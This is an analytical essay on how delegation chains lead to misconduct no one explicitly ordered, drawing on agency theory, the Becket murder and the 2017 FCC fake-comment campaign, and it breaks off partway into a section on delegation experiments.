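# How Delegation Chains Produce Misconduct That No One Ordered

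## What a delegation chain is, and what counts as an order

A delegation chain is a series of hand-overs in which each party that takes on a task passes some or all of it to somebody else. Much ordinary work gets done this way. A company hires a contractor, the contractor hires subcontractors, and the people who do the job may never learn who is paying for it. Sometimes those people cheat, and investigators find no one above them who told them to. Unordered misconduct is wrongdoing committed in the course of a delegated task when no one who handed the task over explicitly told anyone to commit it. It can be hard to tell whether a case fits this definition, because people have many ways of asking for something without saying it.

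The usual terms for a single hand-over come from economics. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a *principal* engages an *agent* to perform some service, which involves "delegating some decision making authority to the agent". *Agency Theory*, a guide to the field, quotes a plainer definition from the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt, in which the principal delegates work and the agent performs it. The longer definition is more useful for understanding misconduct because an agent with authority to make decisions chooses the means. Jensen and Meckling saw good reason to expect that a self-interested agent will not always choose as the principal would like. The principal can pay for monitoring and the agent can offer guarantees, but the agent's choices will usually still differ somewhat from what the principal wants.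 The agent may be a person, a company or an AI system, which in this role is called an *AI agent*.

### A petition with three intermediaries

Suppose a soft-drink company wants 100,000 signatures on a petition against a sugar tax. It hires a political consultant and pays $3.00 a signature. The consultant hires an advocacy firm at $2.20, the firm hires a marketing company at $1.20, and the marketing company hires a vendor overseas at 40 cents. In this invented example, an honest canvasser earns $20 an hour and gathers ten signatures an hour, so a real signature costs $2.00.

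Each of the five parties is a *link*. The soft-drink company is the sponsor, the vendor does the work, and the three parties between them are intermediaries, each an agent to the party above and a principal to the party below. The 100,000 signatures are the *target*, the measurable result that each agent has agreed to reach. A *limit* is a rule that forbids some way of reaching it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for handing work to AI agents, counts such limits, which it calls constraints, among the basic features of any delegated task, and includes operational, ethical and legal ones.

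The company's contract with the consultant contains a limit: real people only, who have read the petition. The consultant copies the clause into the next contract. The advocacy firm shortens it to "in compliance with applicable law", and the marketing company sends the vendor an email with a number and a date. The target has come through four hand-overs intact, because everyone's fee depends on it. Nobody's fee depends on the limit. (A chain of roughly this shape produced fake public comments in the American dispute over net neutrality.)

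A principal can also limit further delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a scheme for controlling what AI agents may access. In this scheme, an agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but the principal may attach conditions, an expiry date, or a maximum chain length K. If the soft-drink company had set K at two, the consultant could have hired the advocacy firm, but the firm could not have hired anyone else.

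### Four cases

Now suppose that 80,000 of the signatures turn out to be forged. At least four different stories could lie behind that.

In the first, the consultant telephones the vendor and tells it to copy names out of old customer lists. This is a *secret order*. The written contracts forbid forgery only for show, and the phone call is still an order even though its secrecy makes it harder to prove.

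Or the consultant gives a *hint*, remarking over lunch that last year's supplier never had trouble with numbers and that nobody ever checks the names. The consultant would be happy with forged signatures and hopes the listener has understood.

It may also be that everyone above the vendor wanted real signatures, but the price and deadline left the vendor little chance of supplying them. This is *predictable misconduct*, which no one wanted but the terms made likely.

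Finally, *unforeseeable misconduct* is misconduct that nothing about the person or the job gave warning of. The pay may have been good and the time ample, but a supervisor with gambling debts forged the sheets and pocketed the canvassers' wages.

| | What the principal said | What the principal wanted | How likely misconduct looked beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret order | Told someone to do it | The misconduct, or what it would bring | Close to certain |
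| Hint | Something short of telling | The misconduct, or was content to have it | Likely |
| Predictable misconduct | A target, perhaps with a limit | An honest result | Likely, to anyone who examined the terms |
| Unforeseeable misconduct | A target, perhaps with a limit | An honest result | No likelier than in any other job |

A secret order differs from a hint in being explicit. A hint differs from predictable misconduct in that the person giving it wants the misconduct to happen, which is hard to prove. Predictable and unforeseeable misconduct differ only in degree, since anyone who hires someone runs some risk of being cheated. The appeal judges of the United Nations war crimes tribunals had to draw a similar line for military commanders. According to IRMCT's *Ordering*, a digest of their rulings kept by the tribunals' successor body, they rejected a test under which awareness of any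 risk, however low, would make a commander guilty of ordering a crime. Every commander who issues an order would have met that test. The judges instead required awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would be committed.

Misconduct that follows a secret order is clearly ordered, and misconduct that was merely predictable, or that no one could have foreseen, is not. Hints are the disputed case. If an order must be explicit, someone who forges a name because of a hint was not ordered to do it. But war crimes judges do not require explicit words. In ICTY's *Applicable Law*, a chapter of the 2000 trial judgement on the commander Tihomir Blaškić by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the judges held that an order "can be explicit or implicit", that circumstantial evidence can prove it, and that the superior need not give it directly to the person who commits the crime. On that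 view, a clear enough hint is an order, however many intermediaries relay it.

The same body of law also limits the idea of an implicit order. Ordering requires a positive act of instruction, and the appeal judges refused to infer one from rank alone. In the case of Théoneste Bagosora, a Rwandan officer, the trial judges had found that he had authority over the army and knew that men under him were taking part in killings. According to IRMCT, the appeal judges held that this authority and knowledge might make him responsible as a superior for his subordinates, but did not show that he had ordered the murder in question. These rules are for war crimes and would need adjusting before being applied to a marketing contract, because a paying customer has much less power over a supplier than an officer has over soldiers.

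### Three hard examples

**Henry II and Thomas Becket.** At Christmas 1170, several bishops came to Henry II of England's court in Normandy to complain that Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, had suspended them. Edward Grim wrote in *Vita S Thomae* that the king lost control and said repeatedly that he had raised up "idle and wretched men who show no loyalty to their lord" and who let a low-born clerk mock him. Four knights of the royal household then crossed the Channel and killed Becket in his cathedral on 29 December. Grim was with Becket at the murder and gives the king's words only as hearsay. The famous line about a "turbulent priest" comes from a chronicle that the bookseller Robert Dodsley wrote in 1740.

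On Grim's wording, Henry insulted his own household but gave no command and did not mention killing. The Medieval Sourcebook's *The Chronicle of "Benedict of Peterborough"* describes the knights leaving "secretly, without the knowledge of the king". What Henry wanted is harder to establish. Roger of Hoveden, in *The Chronicle*, records that Henry swore on holy relics in 1172 that he had "neither commanded nor wished" the archbishop's death, but he needed that oath to make his peace with the pope, so it is weak evidence of his wishes. He could perhaps have worked out what was coming. Becket's friend John of Salisbury reported a very similar outburst from 1166. Nobody had killed Becket after that one, so Henry may have thought of such talk as mere temper, but he had also had four years to reflect on how armed men might interpret it.

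In *The Life of Thomas Becket*, another English version of Grim's work, the knights land in England and gather followers by falsely claiming to act on the king's orders. If Grim is right that they lied, they knew they had no order and felt they needed one. On the surviving evidence, then, there was no secret order. Whether Henry hinted depends on whether he wanted Becket killed, which the sources cannot settle. If he did not, the murder looks like predictable misconduct, because a furious king who calls his armed retainers disloyal makes it rather likely that some of them will try to prove their loyalty.

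Suppose the consultant tells the advocacy firm, **"I don't want to know how you do it."** People often say this innocently, to plumbers for instance, and mean only that they leave the method to someone who understands it. The words name no forbidden act, and their meaning depends on what the speaker already suspects. If the firm has just quoted a price far below everyone else's, the consultant has seen a *red flag*, a sign of misconduct that a principal saw or could easily have seen, and the firm now learns from the remark that no one will enforce the limit. In this example, unlike Henry's, the consultant knows little by choice, since a single question would have revealed nearly everything. *Deliberate ignorance* is the choice not to learn a fact because knowing it would bring a duty or blame.

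One can judge what the consultant wanted by asking whether he would still have taken the signatures after hearing the answer. If so, the remark was a hint. If he would have cancelled the contract, the remark was careless and the forgery was predictable misconduct. The Blaškić trial judges would not accept ignorance as a defence when it came from a commander's own negligence, but they did excuse a commander who had been diligent and still did not know. Courts that deal with companies use their own tests.

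**Some targets cannot be met honestly.** The vendor in the petition chain receives $40,000 to collect 100,000 signatures. At $20 an hour, that buys 2,000 hours of canvassing, which yields 20,000 real signatures and leaves the vendor 80,000 short. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes criteria for a properly assigned task. Two of them are that the agent can achieve the task with the support available and that it does not conflict with the agent's other duties. The paper gives the example of an engineer ordered to deliver on time when that would mean neglecting a duty to make the product safe. The vendor's task meets neither criterion. Still, an impossible target does not force anyone to forge signatures. The vendor could turn the job down, or hand over 20,000 signatures and admit the shortfall.

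The answers differ from link to link. The sponsor asked for real signatures, presumably wanted them, and paid $3.00 for each when collecting one costs $2.00. The consultant passed on $2.20, which was still enough. The job became impossible at the next link, when the advocacy firm offered $1.20. The sponsor's terms can therefore be fair while the vendor's are unworkable, and the sponsor won't know this unless it asks what the people at the bottom are paid. The marketing company did not have to ask, because it set the 40 cents itself. If it worked out that this was too little and placed the order anyway, "nobody wanted this" is a weak defence. The appeal judges in Blaškić's case treated giving an order while aware of a substantial likelihood of crime as accepting that crime.

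### Causing, blame, accountability and liability

"Who was responsible for the forged signatures?" can mean at least four different things. Porter and colleagues distinguish several senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causing* a harm means only being one of the things that brought it about. Under their test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The vendor's willingness to forge, the money, the deadline and the lack of any check make up such a set, and the set would not have sufficed without the money. So the soft-drink company helped to cause the forgeries even if it behaved impeccably.

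*Being to blame* means deserving moral criticism for what happened. The vendor's manager who chose to copy the names is to blame. The company was also a cause, but it is not to blame because it paid a fair price and had no warning. *What's my role?* (2024) states that causing a harm is generally necessary for moral responsibility for it, but not sufficient. Philosophers have long argued about how to divide blame when many people each did a little.

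*Being accountable* means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) calls that someone a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement. The advocacy firm is accountable to the consultant, who can demand to see the signature sheets and withhold the fee. A court or professional body can also be a forum, even though it is not a principal. Publishing the sheets on a website would not by itself make the firm accountable, because nobody in particular would be entitled to an explanation. Tomašev and colleagues want accountability to run link by link. In a chain from A to B to C, where A has no contract with C, B would have to check C's work and answer to A for it, and could not avoid this by blaming C.

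*Being liable* means having a legal duty to pay or be punished. An employer may have to compensate the victims of an employee's fraud even though the employer did nothing wrong. The sources disagree about whether liability requires causing the harm. Porter and colleagues hold that it does, while *What's my role?* allows that a person can be vicariously liable for what someone else did without having helped cause it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an employer who hired the fraudster and assigned the work will usually count as a cause under Porter and colleagues' broad test.

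Someone can be responsible in one of these four senses without being responsible in the others. Henry denied having ordered or wanted the murder but, Roger of Hoveden reports, feared that the knights had acted because they saw how agitated he was. So he conceded that he might have caused it. He then accounted for himself before two cardinals and accepted heavy penalties, including a year's pay for two hundred knights to defend Jerusalem. How far he was to blame is still an open question. In Porter and colleagues' view, an AI agent at the end of a chain can cause a harm and can have tasks, but it can be neither morally responsible nor liable, since no legal system treats it as a person and, they argue, it cannot choose to act differently. Any blame and any damages must then fall on people or institutions.

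### Conspiracies and rogue employees

A conspiracy requires a shared plan, but a delegation chain can produce misconduct without one. Blaškić's defence lawyers, summarising an earlier appeal ruling, told the court that liability for a common design requires at least proof of a criminal design and of the accused's intent to further it. In a delegation chain, the consultant and the advocacy firm each want a fee, and each makes a lawful-looking contract with one neighbour in the chain. Forgeries can follow without any two parties having agreed on them. A chain can also contain a conspiracy. If the marketing company and the vendor agree that the names will be false, they are conspirators, but the sponsor three hand-overs up is still only a customer.

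The rogue-employee explanation oversimplifies in the opposite way, by blaming one person and clearing everyone else. It does fit some cases, such as the supervisor with gambling debts, and Tomašev and colleagues list the "malicious delegatee", who accepts a task intending harm, among the threats to networks of AI agents. One can test the explanation by imagining someone else in the same position. With an ordinary supervisor in the gambler's place, the forgeries would stop. But if another vendor joined the petition chain at 40 cents a signature and with the same deadline, the sponsor would probably get either forged names again or only 20,000 real ones.

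## The fake public comment campaigns

The sugar-tax petition is invented, but the American broadband industry paid for a similar real campaign in 2017, and the vendors at the end of the chain forged millions of names. A US federal agency that wants to adopt a new rule must almost always publish the proposal first and let anyone comment on it. The agency has to consider the comments but doesn't have to follow them. Officials insist that they go by the substance of the comments and not the quantity, according to BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, a 2019 investigation. But agencies often publish tallies, so a large number of comments is useful to a lobbyist.

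The dispute was over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had made it a binding rule in 2015. Two years later a new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed to repeal it, and the agency received more than 22 million comments, over five times as many as in the previous round. Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to her breakdown, as reported in *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million, a 19-year-old in California produced another 7.7 million on the opposite side, and a source that her investigators could not identify produced some 1.6 million more, also in favour of keeping the rule. The industry spent $4.2 million, which is about 49 cents for each of its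 fake comments, or slightly less if the money also paid for the half a million fake letters sent to Congress.

### From Broadband for America to LCX

The sponsor was Broadband for America, an industry group representing AT&T, Comcast, Cox and others. It wanted the comments to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, a phrase Law & Crime quoted from James's report. The executives mainly wanted a large number of comments. One of them, a former FCC chairman, explained in an email that Pai could then talk about how many comments were on his side. The organisers also hid the industry's part in the campaign.

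Broadband for America hired Century Strategies, the firm of Ralph Reed, a political strategist and leading figure of the Christian right. Reed brought in Media Bridge, a Virginia consultancy founded by Shane Cory, a former executive director of the Libertarian Party. Media Bridge advertised its skill at "overwhelming government agencies" and told potential clients that a million dollars would most likely get them a million supporters or more. Cory then brought in LCX Digital, a small advertising agency in Southern California, to find the commenters.

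LCX offered to place advertisements on websites across the internet and to collect, from the people who responded, their names, their contact details and their consent to a comment. It then reported that more than 1.5 million people had agreed. None of them had, as James found and as BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reported in 2021. LCX had copied the details of about 1.4 million people from records that someone had stolen and dumped online in 2016. Most of the remaining 100,000 or so came from a list that it had supplied to one of the intermediaries a year earlier, for a different FCC proceeding. Media Bridge uploaded the results. (James did not name the advertising agency in 2021. BuzzFeed News had already identified it as LCX, and James named it herself in 2023.)

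The industry's campaign hired six lead generators, including LCX, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*. These firms collect consumers' contact details and sell them to other businesses. Nearly 80% of the industry's comments were supposed to come through co-registration, in which people signing up for a discounted children's film or a free trial of a male enhancement product would also see an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality. The rest were supposed to come from online advertisements like the ones LCX promised. But the other lead generators cheated too. They took names and addresses they had already collected and reported that these people had joined the campaign.

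LCX could plausibly be described as a rogue company. Jeff Marder, a co-founder who sued for his share of the profits in 2011, testified under oath that the business was "completely fraudulent" and that it bought personal data and passed the people off as willing customers. Marder had a financial stake in the case, which settled before trial, but James's investigators later caught LCX doing nearly the same thing. They also found at least three other advocacy campaigns in which LCX had fabricated all or nearly all of its records of consent.

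If LCX had turned the job down, the industry would still have received millions of fake comments. LCX and another Californian firm, Lead ID, each fabricated responses for 1.5 million consumers, working independently, according to The Independent. James wrote that the lead generators in each case "simply resorted to fraud in order to meet their goals". One bad vendor therefore can't explain the affair, because five other firms also committed fraud. However, six firms from one trade are a small sample, and the trade may attract people who cut corners.

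### Traces of copying

BuzzFeed News worked out much of this two years before James reported, without access to the companies' internal emails. The FCC had let campaigners upload comments in bulk through a file-sharing account and later released details of the uploads, which often showed who had sent what. One batch of 1.9 million comments had come from Cory's Media Bridge email address. After the reporters removed exact duplicates, just over 1.5 million were left.

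They ran large samples of the email addresses from the bulk uploads through Have I Been Pwned, a website that checks addresses against hundreds of known data breaches. In the Media Bridge batch, 94% of the addresses appeared in a single breach, at Modern Business Solutions, a data management company in Texas. No other major uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50%. Media Bridge answered that a high match rate is a sign of valid data, since most Americans appear in some breached database. That would explain why nearly every address had leaked somewhere, but not why people answering advertisements all over the internet would nearly all appear in the same breach.

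The names and street addresses also matched the stolen records, including one address with underscores in place of spaces. So did some obviously fake entries. The comments against net neutrality included submissions from "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, and "Boba Fett" of Colleyville, Texas. Media Bridge said that every campaign collects Star Wars names because people type in whatever they like. That was plausible, since the proceeding as a whole included 15 comments from "Barack Obama". But this Skywalker's email and street address exactly matched those of a Luke Skywalker in the stolen file. Someone had presumably entered them as a joke on a different form years before, and LCX copied them with the other records.

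That left 6% of the batch. In 2016, when the FCC was considering a rule about cable television boxes, it received about 100,000 comments within a few days with wording from the conservative group American Commitment. A year later, 99.9% of those names and addresses appeared again in Media Bridge's upload on net neutrality. To get that result honestly, a campaign would have had to find some 99,900 of the same people and persuade them all to comment on a new subject, even though some would have moved, lost interest or died. Annie Reeves had died before either set of comments was filed, but both included one under her name. According to her daughter, she never followed policy debates.

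For *Fake Comments*, the New York Office of the Attorney General's 2021 report, James's investigators used largely different evidence: internal emails, planning documents, invoices, bank records and hundreds of millions of data records. They found nearly the same split, with 1.4 million names from the breach and about 100,000 from the earlier list. How LCX produced its comments is therefore about as well established as anything in the case.

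### What the intermediaries said

John Hilinski, another of LCX's founders, did not answer BuzzFeed News' questions, and neither did Broadband for America. The two intermediaries replied through lawyers.

Reed's lawyer said it would be false and defamatory to suggest that Reed or Century Strategies had "knowingly and willingly" used people's names without permission. The lawyer wrote that Century Strategies had told its partners and vendors to follow "above-industry standards", including a requirement that each person give a name, address, email address and phone number, and that the vendors had assured the firm they checked all names and addresses against public databases. If this is accurate, Century Strategies did send a limit down the chain along with the target, but it was the wrong limit for preventing the use of names without permission. Checking a name against a public database shows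 that the person exists, and nearly all the people whose records LCX copied did exist. The vendors would have had to contact them to find out whether they had agreed to anything.

Media Bridge's lawyer, the former congressman Bob Barr, accused BuzzFeed News of preparing a "hit-piece" and denied any fraud. Barr pointed out that Media Bridge had submitted its comments openly, with contact details in case of problems, unlike whoever had sent in millions from foreign accounts and made-up data. That openness is some evidence that Media Bridge didn't know the comments were forged, because a firm that knew would have had a reason to hide. BuzzFeed News had accused both Media Bridge and LCX of misappropriating names, whereas James attributed the copying to the advertising agency. But an intermediary that takes no part in misconduct can still fail to notice a great deal of it. About 100,000 of the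 names LCX delivered were ones it had already delivered to one of the intermediaries the year before. Anyone there who compared the two lists would have seen that they were practically identical.

### What the funders knew

James found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm, which she did not name, had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law, although she called their conduct troubling. The finding deserves some weight because her office analysed tens of thousands of internal emails and would probably have found a written order to fake comments, though it might not have found a spoken one.

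The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only the start of the campaign. Her office wrote that it had no evidence of direct knowledge "at the inception of the campaign", then described red flags (Washington Examiner, *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*). In May 2017, shortly after Broadband for America began submitting comments, journalists started to find people who had never written the comments submitted under their names. The group and its lobbying firm discussed the news stories in emails and sent each other links, according to the report as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The warning signs continued for months, and the organisers ignored them.

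The funders kept accepting the comments after learning that somebody was forging names. This would suggest they were content with forgeries if they knew the forgers were their own vendors, but they may not have known. The proceeding was full of fakes from several sources, and sponsors who had paid for real comments could tell themselves that the stories were about someone else's. Calling a few dozen of the supposed commenters would probably have settled the matter in an afternoon. It has not been proved whether nobody thought of this or somebody preferred not to know.

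### Who paid

All the money James recovered came from vendors. Three settled in 2021 for the sums Law & Crime reported. Three more settled in May 2023 for a total of $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Good Jobs First, which keeps a database of corporate penalties, puts LCX's share of that at $400,000, leaving $215,000 for the other two. The payments combined penalties with disgorgement, the surrender of profits from wrongdoing.

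| Vendor | Year | Paid | Fake comments or responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2021 | $3,700,000 | About 5.4 million together with the next two |
| Opt-Intelligence | 2021 | $550,000 | See above |
| React2Media | 2021 | $150,000 | See above |
| LCX | 2023 | $400,000 | 1.5 million |
| Lead ID | 2023 | Part of $215,000 | 1.5 million |
| Ifficient | 2023 | Part of $215,000 | More than 840,000 |

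Together the six paid about $5.0 million, more than the sponsor had spent on the whole campaign. The comparison is slightly misleading for the 2021 settlements, because Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns. The three companies also had to change how they ran any future campaigns. LCX paid $400,000, or 27 cents for each person whose consent it fabricated. Broadband for America, Century Strategies and Media Bridge were not among the companies that settled.

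The sponsor also got the policy it wanted when the FCC voted 3–2 to repeal the rule in December 2017. The vote followed party lines, so the fake comments may not have affected it.

### Texas and South Carolina

LCX had already caused trouble in Texas, where state legislators received more than 17,000 letters in early 2017 in favour of subsidies for homeschooling and private school fees. One went to state representative Drew Springer under the name of Rick Hardcastle, who had held the seat before him and knew him well. Hardcastle said the letter was fake and that everybody knew he opposed school vouchers. Springer then phoned dozens of people whose names were on the letters he had received, and none remembered sending one.

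The sponsor was a nonprofit, Texans for Education Opportunity, which had hired the consulting firm of Mary Cheney, a daughter of the former vice president. Cheney's firm had then hired LCX. Stacy Hock, who chaired the nonprofit's board, told BuzzFeed News that her group had not known LCX existed until the allegations surfaced. This is quite believable, since the group had no direct dealings with LCX. For the same reason, nobody at the nonprofit could have looked into LCX's record without first asking Cheney's firm who would do the work.

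Cheney was better placed to check, and at first she defended LCX. She said Hilinski had been in the industry for decades and had worked with billion-dollar companies. She also argued that a few errors in the data did not prove fraud, because any mass campaign contains some, and said her firm's spot checks had found "nothing out of the ordinary". But a phone call would have disproved some of what Hilinski said about himself. He claimed to have co-founded the search engine AltaVista, but its co-founder Louis Monier said Hilinski had never been involved. LCX's website listed a business degree from the University of Southern California, which has no record of it.

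BuzzFeed News examined the same data and found that Texans had signed the letter as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. or any other hour. Signatures from real people should have clustered in the daytime, when people are much busier online, while times filled in at random would be spread evenly. All 11 signers from the town of Keene had supposedly approved their letters through internet addresses that belonged to a Major League Baseball company in New York. Spot checks can easily miss such patterns, because a single signature at 3 a.m. is not strange and the even spread shows only when somebody counts thousands of signatures by the hour.

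Hock called the findings "alarming", and Cheney said her firm had demanded an explanation from LCX. Neither had received one when BuzzFeed News published its story. LCX had earlier told the *Texas Tribune* that people had sent the letters in response to its online advertisements. The Travis County district attorney opened an investigation and closed it a year and a half later without publishing findings, so the evidence of fraud in Texas, though strong, has never been tested in court.

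In February 2018, South Carolina lawmakers received a flood of emails opposing measures as a threat to the sale of the Scana Corporation to Dominion Energy. Gary Simrill, the majority leader of the state House, received one from a close friend, William Barron, and wondered why Barron would send him a form letter. When he clicked reply, he saw an email address he had never seen Barron use. He called Barron, who said somebody was impersonating him. None of Simrill's Republican colleagues could find a constituent who had really sent one of the emails.

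The Consumer Energy Alliance, an industry group with Dominion among its members, had solicited the emails. A source told BuzzFeed News that the Alliance had hired Media Bridge, which had again enlisted LCX. The Alliance asked the state's attorney general to investigate, reviewed its vendors' data, found "discrepancies" and suspended such campaigns until there were better safeguards. It acted only after the accusations were public and its own reputation was at risk, but Broadband for America had also read public accusations and carried on. If the source is right, Media Bridge kept using LCX after months of press reports about fake comments to the FCC.

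### A student without a chain

A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality. Nobody hired the student, and no vendor was involved. The student submitted nearly as many fake comments as the industry's vendors combined, so fraud on this scale does not require a delegation chain.

The student's case is much easier to judge because the student both wanted the comments and forged them. In the industry's campaign, the people who wanted the comments were not the ones who forged them, and in LCX's case there were two firms in between, each with a lawyer's letter explaining why it was not at fault. The student also made up names, while the vendors used those of real people, and some families found comments on a government website under a dead parent's name. The vendors probably used real names because the names had to look genuine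 to their customers, the firms above them in the chain, and copying a real name and address is the surest way to pass a validation check.

### Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to shift sales towards electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while an item usually draws only a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

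The *Los Angeles Times* reported in February 2026 that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that sells what it calls an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). The district had already become suspicious and tried to verify a sample. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Five replied, of whom two said they had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. The district concluded that five replies were too few to judge the batch.

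Staff had noticed other oddities. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick email address. The shared address proves little, since a platform that forwards messages for willing users might well send them all from one address.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Months before the exposure, he and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, cheerfully described the campaign in a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected Victory*. Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters" and CiviClick had told him, "these are the results that we guarantee". CiviClick met its targets early in two rounds of outreach. Clevinger said the company had approached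 more than half a million people from its own database, which would mean roughly one message for every 25 people. On this account, the principal asked for genuine messages and the vendor worked hard to find them. But CiviClick had also guaranteed the public's response in advance, which no vendor can honestly control.

After the exposure, Klink told the *Los Angeles Times* that CiviClick was a "trusted partner" and had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. He did not say who had paid. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. That connection has drawn much suspicion, but nobody has shown that Sempra or the gas company funded the emails. The vendor is well known but the sponsor is still unidentified, unlike in the Texas case, where the sponsor had not heard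 of the vendor.

It is also unclear whether AI was involved in the campaign. Clevinger has denied using AI tools in it, but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients such tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported in June 2026 that the district had not definitively concluded that AI wrote the emails. Whether the people named had agreed matters more to the question of fraud, because someone can knowingly send a letter that a machine wrote. LCX forged the consent of 1.5 million people using only a stolen list and templates.

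Klink thought CiviClick's work had "made the ultimate difference", and insiders at the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. They may be right, but the board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had warned its members that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost.

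In March 2026, twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). A state senator had already introduced SB 1159, a bill to stop AI systems from counting as members of the public. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. Fraud in the Southern California campaign remains an allegation, and the most direct evidence for it is three people's denials.

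### The Bay Area, North Carolina and New Mexico

The officials' letter also covered a smaller campaign around San Francisco. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had organised the Common Sense Coalition, which used a platform called Speak4 to email board members of the regional air district about pollution rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails. According to a *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation summarised in Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities*, at least 10 went out under the names of people who had not consented. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign used none. The *Los Angeles Times* corrected Nichols's opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* on that point.

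Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, added that the oil company gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron did not comment, and a spokesman for the Council did not answer questions about what the money was for. The *Chronicle* had exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded the emails. That spring, the air district's staff recommended that the board delay its rule on gas water heaters by a year.

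In North Carolina, CiviClick had worked on a campaign for a gas pipeline. In 2025, two county commissioners there replied to emails they thought were from constituents, but the constituents said they had not sent any.

The newest case concerns Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI in New Mexico. Residents said that canvassers for the project had approached them and that comments supporting it later appeared under their names without their permission. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments on the project's air quality permit. *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* (Bowling, 2026) reported the results in October. About 60% of the comments were copies of one form letter supporting the project. Another 4,700, mostly opposing it, came from 17 internet addresses. Torrez stressed that his letter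 "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment", and he asked the developers, their consultants and their vendors to preserve their records.

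## Why people do through others what they avoid doing themselves

Few cable executives would sit down with a stolen file and type a dead woman's name into a comment form. Yet the executives behind Broadband for America paid for a campaign whose vendors did such things. Ignorance explains part of the difference, because the person who copies a name knows where it came from, and a sponsor three hand-overs away may not. But in laboratory experiments, even people who know exactly what will happen are more willing to bribe an official or deceive a stranger when somebody else delivers the money or the message.

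### Sharing money through an agent

Economists study this with the *dictator game*. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money, say $10, and the dictator decides how much to pass to a second player, the recipient, who must accept the decision. The players are usually anonymous strangers, so a selfish dictator can keep the whole $10 without consequences. Most dictators still give something. Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred such experiments in *Dictator Games* (2011) and found that dictators gave away about 28% on average, although more than a third gave nothing.

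*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which some principals decided over repeated rounds how much to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Agents were paid when principals hired them, so they competed for the work, and a principal who disliked how much an agent had shared could hire a different one later. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

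Principals in this game can get a selfish outcome without asking for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anna would give $2 if she made the decision herself. She hires an agent who shares $3, which she finds a little too generous, so she switches to one who shares $1. That is less than she would have given, but the agent made the decision and she sees no reason to complain. Her first agent now has to share less to win customers back. Once some agent shares nothing, Anna and the other principals can drift to that agent too. After a few rounds the recipients get nothing, although no principal has told an agent to give nothing and Anna would have been embarrassed to do so herself.

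Agents had to please the principals to get paid, and this competition helps to explain why the sharing fell so far, but it can't explain why the principals were pleased. If they had wanted recipients to have $2, an agent who shared $2 would have kept their business. Principals who had to decide for themselves gave more, and concern for what the recipient took home cannot be the only reason, because someone who cared only about that would want the same amount shared whoever did the sharing. Hamman and colleagues suggest that people delegate partly to avoid taking direct responsibility for selfish or unethical behaviour. Agents might also change what a principal regards as normal, for example if they all share nothing. Both explanations could be true, and both could apply to a consultant who hears that everyone in the trade gets names from the same sort of vendor.

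### Bribes and lies

In Hamman and colleagues' game, an agent chose how much to share, so a principal could truthfully say that someone else had made the choice. *Intermediaries in corruption* (Drugov, Hamman and Serra, 2013) removed that excuse by using an intermediary who could not decide anything.

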